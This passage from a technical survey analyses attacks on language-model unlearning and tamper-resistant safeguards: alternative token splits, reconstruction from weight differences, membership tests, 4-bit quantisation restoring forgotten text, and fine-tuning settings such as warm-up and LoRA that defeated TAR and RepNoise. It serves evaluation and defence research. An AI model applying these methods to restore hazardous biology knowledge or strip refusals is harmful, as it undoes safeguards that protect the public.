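An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and split the input text into tokens in a nonstandard way, which a hosted service wouldn't allow. A language model's software normally splits a given text in one standard way, but many others are possible. A four-letter word can be split in eight ways, and the number doubles with each extra letter, although the model's vocabulary may not contain every piece. Unlearning usually uses the standard split, so a different one may avoid the effect of unlearning while still conveying the question.

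*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack called Toketive. The attacker has the released weights and can read internal states, but has neither the original model nor any training data, and doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used. Toketive compares the representation of each alternative split with that of the standard one. It looks for splits that differ enough that the unlearning no longer takes effect, but not so much that the model no longer connects the question with the fact.

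The evaluation covered five models, six datasets and six methods of editing or unlearning facts. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits brought back the original answer. The attack achieved an F1 score of 84.2% at detecting which facts had changed, a measure that penalises both missed changes and false alarms. The original answer was among its first five guesses 74.5% of the time, though the attacker would still have to work out which of the five was right.

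These figures don't apply to most of the methods discussed so far, because Baser and colleagues studied methods that locate the part of the model responsible for a fact and change only that part. They excluded unlearning by fine-tuning on the grounds that it mainly suppresses answers without removing the underlying knowledge, but their own results show that the localised methods often leave the knowledge in place too. In their tests, fine-tuning resisted alternative splits better, but its side effects on related knowledge were 5.2 times as large. Adapting a localised method to cover the splits that had leaked also made it more resistant, but it then disturbed more of the neighbouring facts.

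## How the developer's architecture, optimiser and learning rate affect recovery

An attacker may need to know how the developer trained a model and made it unlearn, for example to build a faithful imitation of it. The developer's settings can also make a model easier or harder to attack, whether or not the attacker knows them. For instance, a small learning rate can leave unlearned text recoverable by anyone who rounds the weights.

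### How the optimiser changes the weight difference

Attacks that search for an input whose gradient matches the weight difference work best if the two point in the same direction. For example, a model might have only two weights, with $g = (0.4, -0.1)$ as the gradient of the unlearning loss. For gradient ascent, $-g$ is the deleted item's ordinary gradient. One step of SGD, the simplest optimiser, changes the weights by $-\eta g$, so the cosine between this change and $-g$ is 1 for any learning rate $\eta$.

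Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the usual size of its gradient. On the first step that estimate comes from a single gradient, so Adam divides each entry by its own size:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx -\eta\,(1, -1).$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Little is left of the gradient except its signs, and the cosine falls to

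$$\frac{0.4 + 0.1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{0.17}} \approx 0.86.$$

The loss can be much greater in a real network. With $d$ weights and gradient $g$, the cosine after a first Adam step is about $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2)$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and $\|g\|_2$ is its length. This is 0.80 if the entries follow a bell curve, but only 0.1 if 1% of them are equally large and the rest are tiny but not zero.

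An attacker who knows that the developer used Adam can rescale each candidate's gradient as Adam would before comparing it with the weight difference. A single Adam step is also easy to recognise, because nearly every weight that changed will have moved by the same amount, the learning rate. Storing the weights at low precision or taking more steps would obscure this pattern.

With momentum, SGD adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step. After $T$ steps, the gradient from step $t$ (counting from zero) has contributed to the total change with weight

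$$\frac{1 - \mu^{T-t}}{1 - \mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum setting. With $\mu = 0.9$ and five steps, the first gradient counts 4.1 times as much as the last. This may help the attacker slightly, since the early gradients come from weights close to the original ones, where the attacker computes gradients too. It would hurt if the developer resumed with the optimiser's memory from the original training, because the first steps would then include old gradients from unrelated data.

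Taking several steps hinders recovery more than momentum does, because each gradient comes from slightly different weights. An attacker who knew the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps could simulate the whole run for each candidate instead of computing one gradient, but this would take far more computation, and they still wouldn't know which retained examples the developer used at each step.

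Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, is easier to handle. In SGD, it moves the weights in the direction of $-\theta_t$, which stays close to $-\theta_o$ over a short run. The attacker has $\theta_o$, so only the size of this movement is unknown.

### Reconstructing text with a known unlearning method

Du and colleagues' attack, TULA-DR, reconstructs deleted text from the difference between a model's weights before and after unlearning. The attacker is a business partner who receives both sets of weights from the developer and knows the unlearning method. Du and colleagues argue that the method is rarely closely guarded, and that a developer may have to disclose it to partners who deploy the model.

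TULA-DR searches over embeddings, the rows of numbers that a language model stores for its tokens, instead of discrete words. The attacker starts with random embeddings and a random label, and computes the gradient that the unlearning method would produce for them in the original model. As in the image attacks, they then adjust their guess to align this gradient with the weight difference. To keep the embeddings realistic, their average length should match the vocabulary's, and each number must stay within the range found among real tokens. Finally, the attacker converts the embeddings back into words.

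The team trained classifiers on 1,000 synthetic comments and deleted one comment. For the dataset labelled by the writer's age, the table shows the percentages of words, in any order, and of adjacent word pairs that were recovered. The KL method makes the model's predictions on the deleted text diverge from the original model's. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the deleted text and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

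| Unlearning method | Pythia-1.4b, words | Pythia-1.4b, pairs | OPT-1.3b, words | OPT-1.3b, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81.0 | 66.8 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| KL | 78.8 | 43.3 | 15.1 | 1.8 |
| NPO | 69.6 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 10.7 |
| Task vector | 81.9 | 65.6 | 41.3 | 16.9 |

The attack recovered an average of 33% of the words from OPT across Du and colleagues' two datasets and four methods, although they report 40%. Few of the recovered words were next to the right neighbours. The same attack therefore gave very different results on two models of almost the same size. The difference could come from the architecture or from the models' earlier training.

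Knowing the unlearning method may matter less here than the threat model implies. At the original weights, NPO's gradient for a single text has exactly the same direction as gradient ascent's. A short task-vector run with SGD also moves the weights in roughly that direction. An attacker who assumed gradient ascent would therefore start with about the right target for three of the four methods. The exception is the KL method, because its divergence starts at zero, where its gradient is also zero. Deliberately running TULA-DR with the wrong method would show how much recovery depends on knowing the right one.

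### Tests that train and unlearn shadow models

Membership attacks can depend much more on the unlearning method. In Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, the attacker knows the data distribution, the training algorithm and the unlearning algorithm, but needs only the unlearned model's probability for the item in question. Their test, U-LiRA, has to decide whether the model learned and unlearned the item or never saw it:

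1. Train many shadow models with the item included, then make each of them unlearn it.
2. Train many others without the item.
3. Record the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the correct answer in every shadow model, and fit a bell curve to each group.
4. Check which curve better explains the real model's log-odds.

Writing $o$ for the real model's log-odds and $\mathcal{N}$ for the height of a bell curve with a given mean and variance, the probability that the developer unlearned the item is

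$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_0, \sigma_0^2)},$$

where the subscript 1 marks the unlearned group and 0 the group that never saw the item.

Using a separate pair of curves for each item makes the test much more sensitive than applying a single rule to every item, because some photographs are easy for a model to classify even if it wasn't trained on them, and others aren't. It also takes a lot of computation. The team trained 256 ResNet-18 models on halves of CIFAR-10 and applied unlearning to each one 40 times, each time with a different set of 200 images from one class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half of which served as shadow models.

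When no unlearning was applied, U-LiRA and a simpler attack both identified training images more than 78% of the time. Against the two strongest unlearning methods, SCRUB and L1-sparse, the simpler attack fell below 55%, which made those methods look nearly perfect. U-LiRA generally did better, so the simpler attack's low score was partly due to its own weakness.

Hayes and colleagues also found that models unlearn different examples at different rates. The same number of steps may hide one person's record but leave another's detectable, either because too little of it was unlearned or because the model's confidence on it fell so low that it stands out. Adjusting the stopping point for each example didn't improve privacy. Even careful tuning of the learning rate and the number of steps may therefore never protect everyone equally.

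#### Choosing the right comparison

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, which introduces a later test called RULI, argues that U-LiRA compares the unlearned item with the wrong models. The models in U-LiRA's second group have not undergone any unlearning. But the real model has unlearned something even if it never saw this item, and unlearning changes its answers to other questions too. RULI's second group therefore also goes through unlearning, with other items removed.

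RULI replaces the bell curves with more flexible curves estimated from the data. It also focuses on items the model has memorised unusually well, and deletes them together with ordinary ones. Against a version of gradient ascent followed by training on retained data, the attack detected at least 20% of these items on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while wrongly flagging 1% of the items the model had never seen. On short word sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it detected up to 54%. Random guessing would detect 1%. These results apply to the people most at risk rather than to a typical person whose data the developer deletes.

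Du and colleagues extend this method in U-LiRA+, which plants mislabelled texts in the training data, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative. A model is unlikely to give the wrong label unless it was trained on that example. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, U-LiRA detected 1.6% of the texts unlearned from OPT-1.3b by gradient ascent, while U-LiRA+ detected 17.2%. An outside attacker can rarely plant such examples, so U-LiRA+ is more useful to an auditor who wants to know the worst case.

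#### What happens if the attacker guesses wrong

A shadow-model attacker who simulates the wrong unlearning method can reach the opposite of the correct conclusion. Suppose models that never saw an item have average log-odds of 3 for the correct answer. Aggressive gradient ascent might lower an unlearned item's average to 1, while a gentle method might leave it at 5 because the model still retains the item. In all three groups, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.

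| Method the attacker simulates | Average if unlearned | Average if never seen | Probability of "unlearned" when the real model gives 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive gradient ascent | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| Gentle method | 5 | 3 | 0.7% |

If the developer used gradient ascent, an attacker who assumed the gentle method would be almost certain that the item was never in the data. The simpler membership attack by Du and colleagues carries a similar risk because the best score to use depends on the unlearning method.

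An attacker who doesn't know the unlearning method can look for clues in the model's behaviour, such as refusals, gibberish or the plausible wrong answers that AltPO encourages. These clues are ambiguous because refusals can have other causes and almost any method can produce gibberish if the developer applies it too strongly.

An attacker who has the model's weights from before and after unlearning has better evidence of how the developer did it. CUT changes only three layers, and SalUn leaves about half of the weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, leaves a distinctive low-rank difference between the two sets of weights, even after the developer merges the add-ons into the model.

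The attacker could also train shadow models for several plausible methods and see which behave most like the real model on an item they know the developer deleted, such as their own record. This multiplies the computation by the number of methods and may still fail if the developer used unusual settings.

### Small learning rates and rounded weights

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. This is called *quantisation*, and it rounds each weight to one of 16 levels at 4 bits per weight, or one of 256 levels at 8 bits.

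Rounding can hide a small change made during unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0500 to 0.0512, and the available levels are evenly spaced between −0.1 and 0.1:

| Precision | Spacing between levels | 0.0500 becomes | 0.0512 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.0133 | 0.0467 | 0.0467 |
| 8-bit | 0.0008 | 0.0498 | 0.0514 |

Rounding to 4 bits can give an original weight and its unlearned counterpart the same value. If this happens to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original.

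Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing an unlearned model can restore much of the forgotten text. They tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels. They ran each method either alone, with ordinary training on retained data, or with a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. The table shows how closely the model's continuations of the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

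| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retained data | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO + retained data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits brought back most of the unlearned wording for three of the methods. Gradient ascent alone resisted recovery only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on questions about retained material.

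The abstract's main result is that unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities retain 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These two figures appear to use different baselines. In the paper's own example, gradient ascent with KL retains 13% at full precision and 89% after rounding, but the 89% is relative to the rounded original model, which had also lost some knowledge. Relative to the unrounded original, it is 76%. The paper also reports two full-precision scores for this method, 13.0 in one table and 23.8 in another, with the same 4-bit score in both.

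Answers to questions about the novels are weaker evidence of recovery than verbatim reproduction. After 4-bit rounding, models unlearned with the four methods that preserve other abilities scored between 32 and 35, but a full-precision model retrained without the novels scored 29. Much of what the unlearned models got right may therefore have come from sources other than the novels. This explanation is less plausible for the verbatim scores, since the retrained model reproduced very little of the novels' wording.

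#### Why the change disappears

Zhang and colleagues attribute this recovery to small learning rates. The MUSE benchmark uses a peak rate of $10^{-5}$ for unlearning, whereas Llama 3 8B's original training used $3 \times 10^{-4}$, thirty times as high. Unlearning methods also penalise damage to retained knowledge, which discourages large changes to the weights. The news results fit this explanation well. After 4-bit rounding, the NPO + KL model scored 34.1 on verbatim text and the original scored 34.2.

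A weight change can survive rounding even if it is smaller than the spacing between levels, because a weight that starts close to a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change. The claim that a change must exceed the spacing is therefore too strict. At 4 bits, where the levels are 0.0133 apart, a change of 0.0012 has about a 9% chance of crossing a boundary if weights are spread evenly between boundaries. A weight that crosses moves by the full 0.0133.

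Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large jumps. The average change is the same, but much noisier. This noise could still undo unlearning that depends on many weights moving together precisely. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to directions in which a slight disturbance to the weights sharply changes how much the model has forgotten. Its remedy is to search for weights at which forgetting is less sensitive to such disturbances.

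#### Who can use this

Rounding a model's weights is one of the easiest attacks. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that it needs no carefully designed questions, further optimisation or access to the developer's training process. The attacker needs the weights but not the original model, and the tools are free and widely used.

A customer of a closed-source service can't round the weights, but the provider may do it to save money. If the provider tests the unlearned model at full precision and then serves a 4-bit version, customers may be able to recover the forgotten text just by asking for it. Testing the version that customers will use would catch this.

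More sophisticated rounding is unlikely to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that use sample texts to reduce rounding errors. On the news articles, NPO with retained data scored about 30 on verbatim text with either method, compared with 33 for simple rounding and 0.3 at full precision.

#### Making fewer, larger changes

Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses a larger learning rate and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. On the novels, it lowered the 4-bit verbatim score from 66.0 to 0.0 for NPO with retained data, and from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with KL. With gradient ascent and retained data, however, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. The team acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

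*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) also reports success with concentrated changes. Its method, LUNAR, makes large changes to one type of weight matrix and leaves the rest alone. Rounding the unlearned models to 8 bits recovered nothing. Rounding to 4 bits had a marginal effect on Llama2-7B and none on Gemma-7B, and made Qwen2-7B forget more. The effect of rounding can therefore depend on the model, even when the unlearning method is the same.

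*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA to concentrate the weight changes from unlearning. On the novels, this raised the 4-bit model's score on retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1 for NPO with retained data. For gradient ascent with KL, scores on the forgotten text stayed near zero. *Fast Unlearning at Scale* reports similarly strong forgetting with its method, MASC. After 4-bit rounding, the MASC model's verbatim score was 0.9 on the novels and 5.8 on the news articles, compared with 94.0 and 46.4 for the original model at the same precision.

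Failure under rounding is a serious problem for the standard unlearning methods at their usual settings, but a developer who expects it can reduce it in several ways. These results therefore make it hard to claim that unlearning in general fails under rounding.

A larger change to the weights may also help against attackers who have both the original and unlearned models. Maheri and colleagues argue that the difference between the two models reveals more when their weights are close together. They also found that items with larger gradients in the original model were easier to detect after unlearning, so two people whose records the developer deletes with the same settings can face very different risks.

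### Whether a cruder optimiser protects the model

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Downgrade to Upgrade* that using an optimiser with less precise gradient information makes unlearning more durable. For example, signSGD and signAdam use only the sign of each entry in the update, so they move every weight by the same amount.

A zeroth-order optimiser doesn't compute gradients at all. It moves the weights slightly in a random direction $u$, measures the loss on either side, and estimates the gradient as

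$$\frac{\ell(\theta + \nu u) - \ell(\theta - \nu u)}{2\nu}\; u,$$

where $\nu$ is the size of the disturbance, and it averages this over several directions. This amounts to minimising the average loss over a small neighbourhood of the weights. If the method succeeds, the model should still forget after someone disturbs the weights a little. The team also tested a hybrid that alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps.

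The table shows verbatim scores before and after 4-bit rounding with GPTQ. GradDiff is the same as gradient ascent with retained data.

| Optimiser | Novels, NPO | Novels, GradDiff | News, NPO | News, GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0 → 48.5 | 0.0 → 60.5 | 0.9 → 34.0 | 5.9 → 26.2 |
| SignSGD | 0.0 → 15.6 | 0.0 → 36.5 | 2.7 → 29.4 | 4.9 → 27.2 |
| SignAdam | 0.0 → 30.7 | 0.0 → 23.9 | 0.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 11.8 |
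| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 12.3 → 11.5 | 21.3 → 17.3 | 21.3 → 16.7 |
| Hybrid | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.2 → 19.0 |

SignAdam leaked less than Adam in all four tests, while signSGD gave a clear improvement only on the novels. The hybrid did very well on the novels, but its score doubled on the news articles with GradDiff. Rounding didn't make the results of zeroth-order unlearning worse, though it had removed less knowledge before rounding.

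Lang and colleagues didn't fully isolate the effect of the optimiser. They chose learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for Adam and the sign-based optimisers, but between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the zeroth-order and hybrid ones. On the novels, the zeroth-order and hybrid optimisers also ran for up to 1,000 steps, while the others made a single pass through the data. Unlearning with the hybrid optimiser may therefore have resisted rounding partly because the weights moved further. Comparing models whose weights had moved the same distance from the original would separate this effect from that of the optimiser itself.

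The comparison between Adam and signAdam is cleaner because both used the same range of learning rates. Even so, signAdam may be more robust only because it always moves each weight by the full learning rate, while Adam takes smaller steps when successive gradients differ.

An optimiser that protects against rounding doesn't necessarily protect against relearning. After 100 steps of training on forgotten data, the sign-based optimisers did better than Adam only occasionally. The zeroth-order optimiser was the most resistant in this comparison, and models on a straight line between its weights and Adam's behaved differently from both. Along the same kind of line for signSGD and signAdam, behaviour stayed about the same. This suggests that the zeroth-order optimiser found a different kind of solution, while the sign-based ones found a slightly sturdier version of Adam's.

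How much unlearning damaged the model's other abilities depended on the optimiser. With NPO on the novels, the average score on three general benchmarks fell from 36.2 to 27.2 with Adam, 25.2 with the hybrid and 32.9 with the zeroth-order optimiser. Unlearning was weakest with the zeroth-order optimiser, which may explain its higher score.

### Which attacks need the architecture

An attacker has to know the model's architecture to compute gradients, because the weights alone don't specify how to run the model. This applies to TULA-DR, the image reconstruction attacks and relearning. It is rarely an obstacle, since a released model normally comes with a description of its architecture and a hosting company needs one to run the service. It could matter to someone who stole only a file of weights.

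Shadow-model attacks need only shadow models that respond to deletion in a similar way to the target model. For example, the attack by Chen and colleagues on simple models still worked well when the shadow models had a different architecture. An attacker who trains a student on the target model's answers can give the student a different architecture, as Sui and colleagues did with one of their datasets. An attacker who only asks the model questions doesn't need to know its architecture.

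#### Planning an attack on a related model

An attacker who can't see inside a model may be able to plan the attack using a related one. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, demonstrate this with an attack that damages knowledge instead of recovering it. The attacker wants the model to lose its knowledge of a target, such as a medical term, that the provider would never agree to delete, so they request the deletion of permitted subjects whose internal representations overlap with the target's. When the provider correctly carries out the request, the model's knowledge of the target also deteriorates.

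To choose these subjects, the attacker compares a model's representation of each one with its representation of the target subject, layer by layer. They first remove patterns that all subjects share, then look for a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The comparison requires access to a model's internal states, so an attacker without the target model's weights uses a smaller or larger model from the same family.

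The target model was Qwen-2.5-7B, and a second language model scored its answers from 0 to 1. The table averages the results for three subject areas and two unlearning methods.

| How the attacker chose the subjects to delete | Average drop in the target's score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 |
| With Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.12 |
| With Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.22 |
| With the target model itself | 0.24 |

The 14B model was almost as useful to the attacker as access to the target model itself, and slightly more useful in two of the six individual tests. The 3B model was only about a third as useful once the effect of random deletions is subtracted. All three models came from the same developer and family, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model from another family would work. It also measures damage rather than recovery, and finding subjects with overlapping representations is easier than reconstructing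 a deleted sentence.

The side effect could mislead an attacker who compares answers before and after an update and assumes that the biggest changes point to the deleted data. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, using gradient ascent to delete subjects that overlapped with socially sensitive topics lowered the score for the subjects by 0.41 and the score for the topics by 0.57, although only the subjects were meant to be deleted. An attacker who looked for the largest change could easily have mistaken the topics for the deletion target.

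## How the attacker's own training settings change the result

Anyone who downloads an unlearned model can choose the learning rate, optimiser, number of steps and batch size for fine-tuning it, as well as the random seed that determines the order of the examples and which weights to train. The developer can't change the model after release, but the attacker can keep trying new settings for as long as they have the resources. Tests of unlearning often cover only a few combinations of these settings, and two well-known defences that had passed such tests failed when other researchers reran the attacks with small changes.

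### Why one setting gives only a lower bound

Let $s$ be one combination of settings and $\theta_s$ the model it produces from the unlearned model $\theta_u$. Write $A(\theta)$ for a model's accuracy on the forgotten material and $U(\theta)$ for its general usefulness, such as its score on an ordinary exam benchmark. The strength of an attack is the highest forget accuracy the attacker can reach over a set of settings $S$, within a compute budget $B$, while keeping the model useful:

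$$A^*(S) = \max_{s \in S} A(\theta_s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta_s) \ge (1-\kappa)\,U(\theta_u), \qquad \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{cost}(s) \le B.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of usefulness the attacker is willing to lose. Trying another setting can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a test at one setting gives only a lower bound. A successful attack at that setting is enough to show that the defence has failed, but an unsuccessful one shows only that the setting doesn't work.

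The following numbers are invented. They show the percentage of questions a model answers correctly after an attacker fine-tunes it at different learning rates.

| Learning rate | Forgotten questions, ordinary unlearning | Forgotten questions, with a defence | General questions, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26 | 25 | 60 |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 41 | 26 | 60 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 62 | 27 | 59 |
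| $10^{-4}$ | 58 | 61 | 56 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 33 | 65 | 31 |

Someone who tested only a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ would report that the defence cut recovery from 62% to 27%. But at $10^{-4}$ recovery is still 61%, so the defence has done little except change which learning rate works best. The last row doesn't count if the attacker will give up at most a tenth of the model's usefulness, because general accuracy there is well below the 54% minimum.

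The amount of computation the attacker uses also matters, since no defence can withstand unlimited retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares safeguards to burglary-resistant safes. A "TL-15" rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly report the training settings and amount of computation that an unlearned model withstood.

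### Rerunning the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues tested two defences whose creators had claimed that they could survive fine-tuning. One was TAR, short for tamper attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It first pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and minimises

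$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell].$$

The loss $\ell_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model's predictions of how the hazardous text continues are still uncertain, and the second term preserves performance on retained data. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms. The model is therefore trained against a particular set of attacks and is not guaranteed to withstand others.

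The rerun used a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR to forget hazardous biology. Before any attack, the model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the rate expected from guessing. All the attacks in the table trained it on biology text from the forget set for 1,000 steps, with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Warm-up means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually.

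| Batch size | Learning rate schedule | Weights trained | Result that TAR's creators reported | Result in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Constant | All | No recovery | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| 64 | Constant | All | About 45% | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| 64 | 30 steps of warm-up, then constant | All | No recovery | Over 60% in the best of five runs |
| 64 | Constant | LoRA add-ons only | Mostly recovered | Mostly recovered |
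| 64 | 100 steps of warm-up, then gradual decay | All | Not tested | Mostly recovered in every run |

In the first three rows, Qi and colleagues changed only the random seed. The original results fell within the range of their five runs, so TAR's creators had reported a real outcome but not the worst one. Their code was supposed to shuffle the training data, but a software library could silently restore a fixed order or a default seed. A real attacker can repeat the attack. If a setting works one time in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one success.

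The longer warm-up made the attack reliable. Without it, the model's loss shot up during the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that enormous gradients caused large, damaging changes to the weights. But with AdamW, the size of the gradient mostly cancels out of the first step, as in the Adam calculation in the previous section. A likelier explanation may be that TAR leaves the model at a point where the loss is so steep that even a normal step overshoots. Warm-up helps in either case because it makes the first steps smaller. The learning rate at the first step is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with 100 warm-up steps, $7 \times 10^{-7}$ with 30, and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with none.

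The same schedule also restored most of the accuracy when the attacker trained only on TAR's own retain set, which suggests the model had never lost the knowledge.

#### How an average hid the failures

The TAR evaluation had covered more settings than most. Of its 28 attacks, 20 used the same biology text with different learning rates, optimisers, schedules, batch sizes and choices of weights to train, and the other eight used three other datasets. The TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

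But the main result was the average over all 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If those two raised accuracy to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 27.5%, which looks like near-perfect protection, although anyone who used LoRA would recover the knowledge. Attackers don't pick a setting at random from the defender's list, so the maximum is the right number to report.

The rerun broke TAR in 1,000 steps, a fifth of the 5,000 that TAR was claimed to withstand, because the rerun used a better schedule. Measuring durability in steps can therefore be misleading.

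#### RepNoise

The other defence, Representation Noising (RepNoise), is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to answer harmful questions. It pushes the model's representations of such questions and answers towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

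Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise against an attack that always used the same data order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times, the worst run at each of the two higher learning rates, $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. Rosati and colleagues had warned that high learning rates could defeat RepNoise, but they had used both of these rates in their own tests.

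The attack code also wrongly trained the model to predict everything in each example, including the meaningless padding that makes examples equally long. After Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training library and trained only on the answers, the attack succeeded more consistently. A defence can therefore look strong because its designers wrote a poor attack, and few readers will check the training code.

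#### The revised version of TAR

The results in the table are for the second version of TAR, which Qi and colleagues used at the request of TAR's creators. The first version had seemed to score no better than chance on WMDP, but it answered over 45% of the biology questions correctly when the testers put them in Llama's usual chat format and read the written answers. The second version fixed this weakness but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

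The published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". This is a much weaker claim than resistance to 5,000 steps, but it is still too strong without a list of the training settings it covers, because LoRA and a longer warm-up both defeated TAR within 1,000 steps.

### A benchmark that searches for the strongest attack

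Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, automate the search. For most of their nine attacks, they try 40 combinations of settings on each model. An optimisation program chooses each new combination based on the earlier results, from these ranges:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Anything from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| Number of steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
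| Schedule | Constant or gradual decay |
| Prompt format | Three formats |
| LoRA rank (size of the add-ons) | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

They discard any combination that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, by more than 10%. They keep the remaining combination with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. This is close to the earlier definition of strength, except that the budget is a number of attempts.

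When the search did not require the model to stay useful, the strongest attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may agree to help with anything, but it would be little use to a criminal.

All 21 models in the main test, five of which had extra defences, reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. A released TAR model did somewhat better than the same model without the defence, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format.

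Booster is the clearest example of a defence that depends on the attacker's settings. It trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's own settings against a weak LoRA attack, which ran for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment scored at least 0.82. Testing only the weak attack could therefore have made Booster look like a solution.

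#### What the search leaves out

The main search fixes the optimiser and the batch size. To check the choice of optimiser, the team ran 70 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AdamW alone and another 70 that could also use SGD or AdaFactor. With the wider choice, the best attacks still used AdamW and were no stronger. Using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best score from about 0.63 to 0.7, so the amount of data mattered more than the optimiser here. The published ranges don't include warm-up, although warm-up made the attack on TAR reliable.

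The benchmark also measures whether a model complies with requests, not whether it can recall forgotten knowledge. Fine-tuning may remove a refusal more easily than it restores a fact, and the best settings for removing refusals may not be the best for restoring facts. The toolkit includes WMDP, so someone could run the same kind of search on unlearned models and report the highest accuracy on questions about the forgotten knowledge.

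Such a search would have to avoid counting lucky guesses as recovery. If 40 attacks all failed and each left the model guessing independently on four-option questions, the best score would still exceed the 25% expected by chance, by about 2 points on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions and about 15 points on a 40-question test. Choosing the setting on half of the questions and reporting accuracy on the other half would remove this bias.

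### A relearning test with one setting

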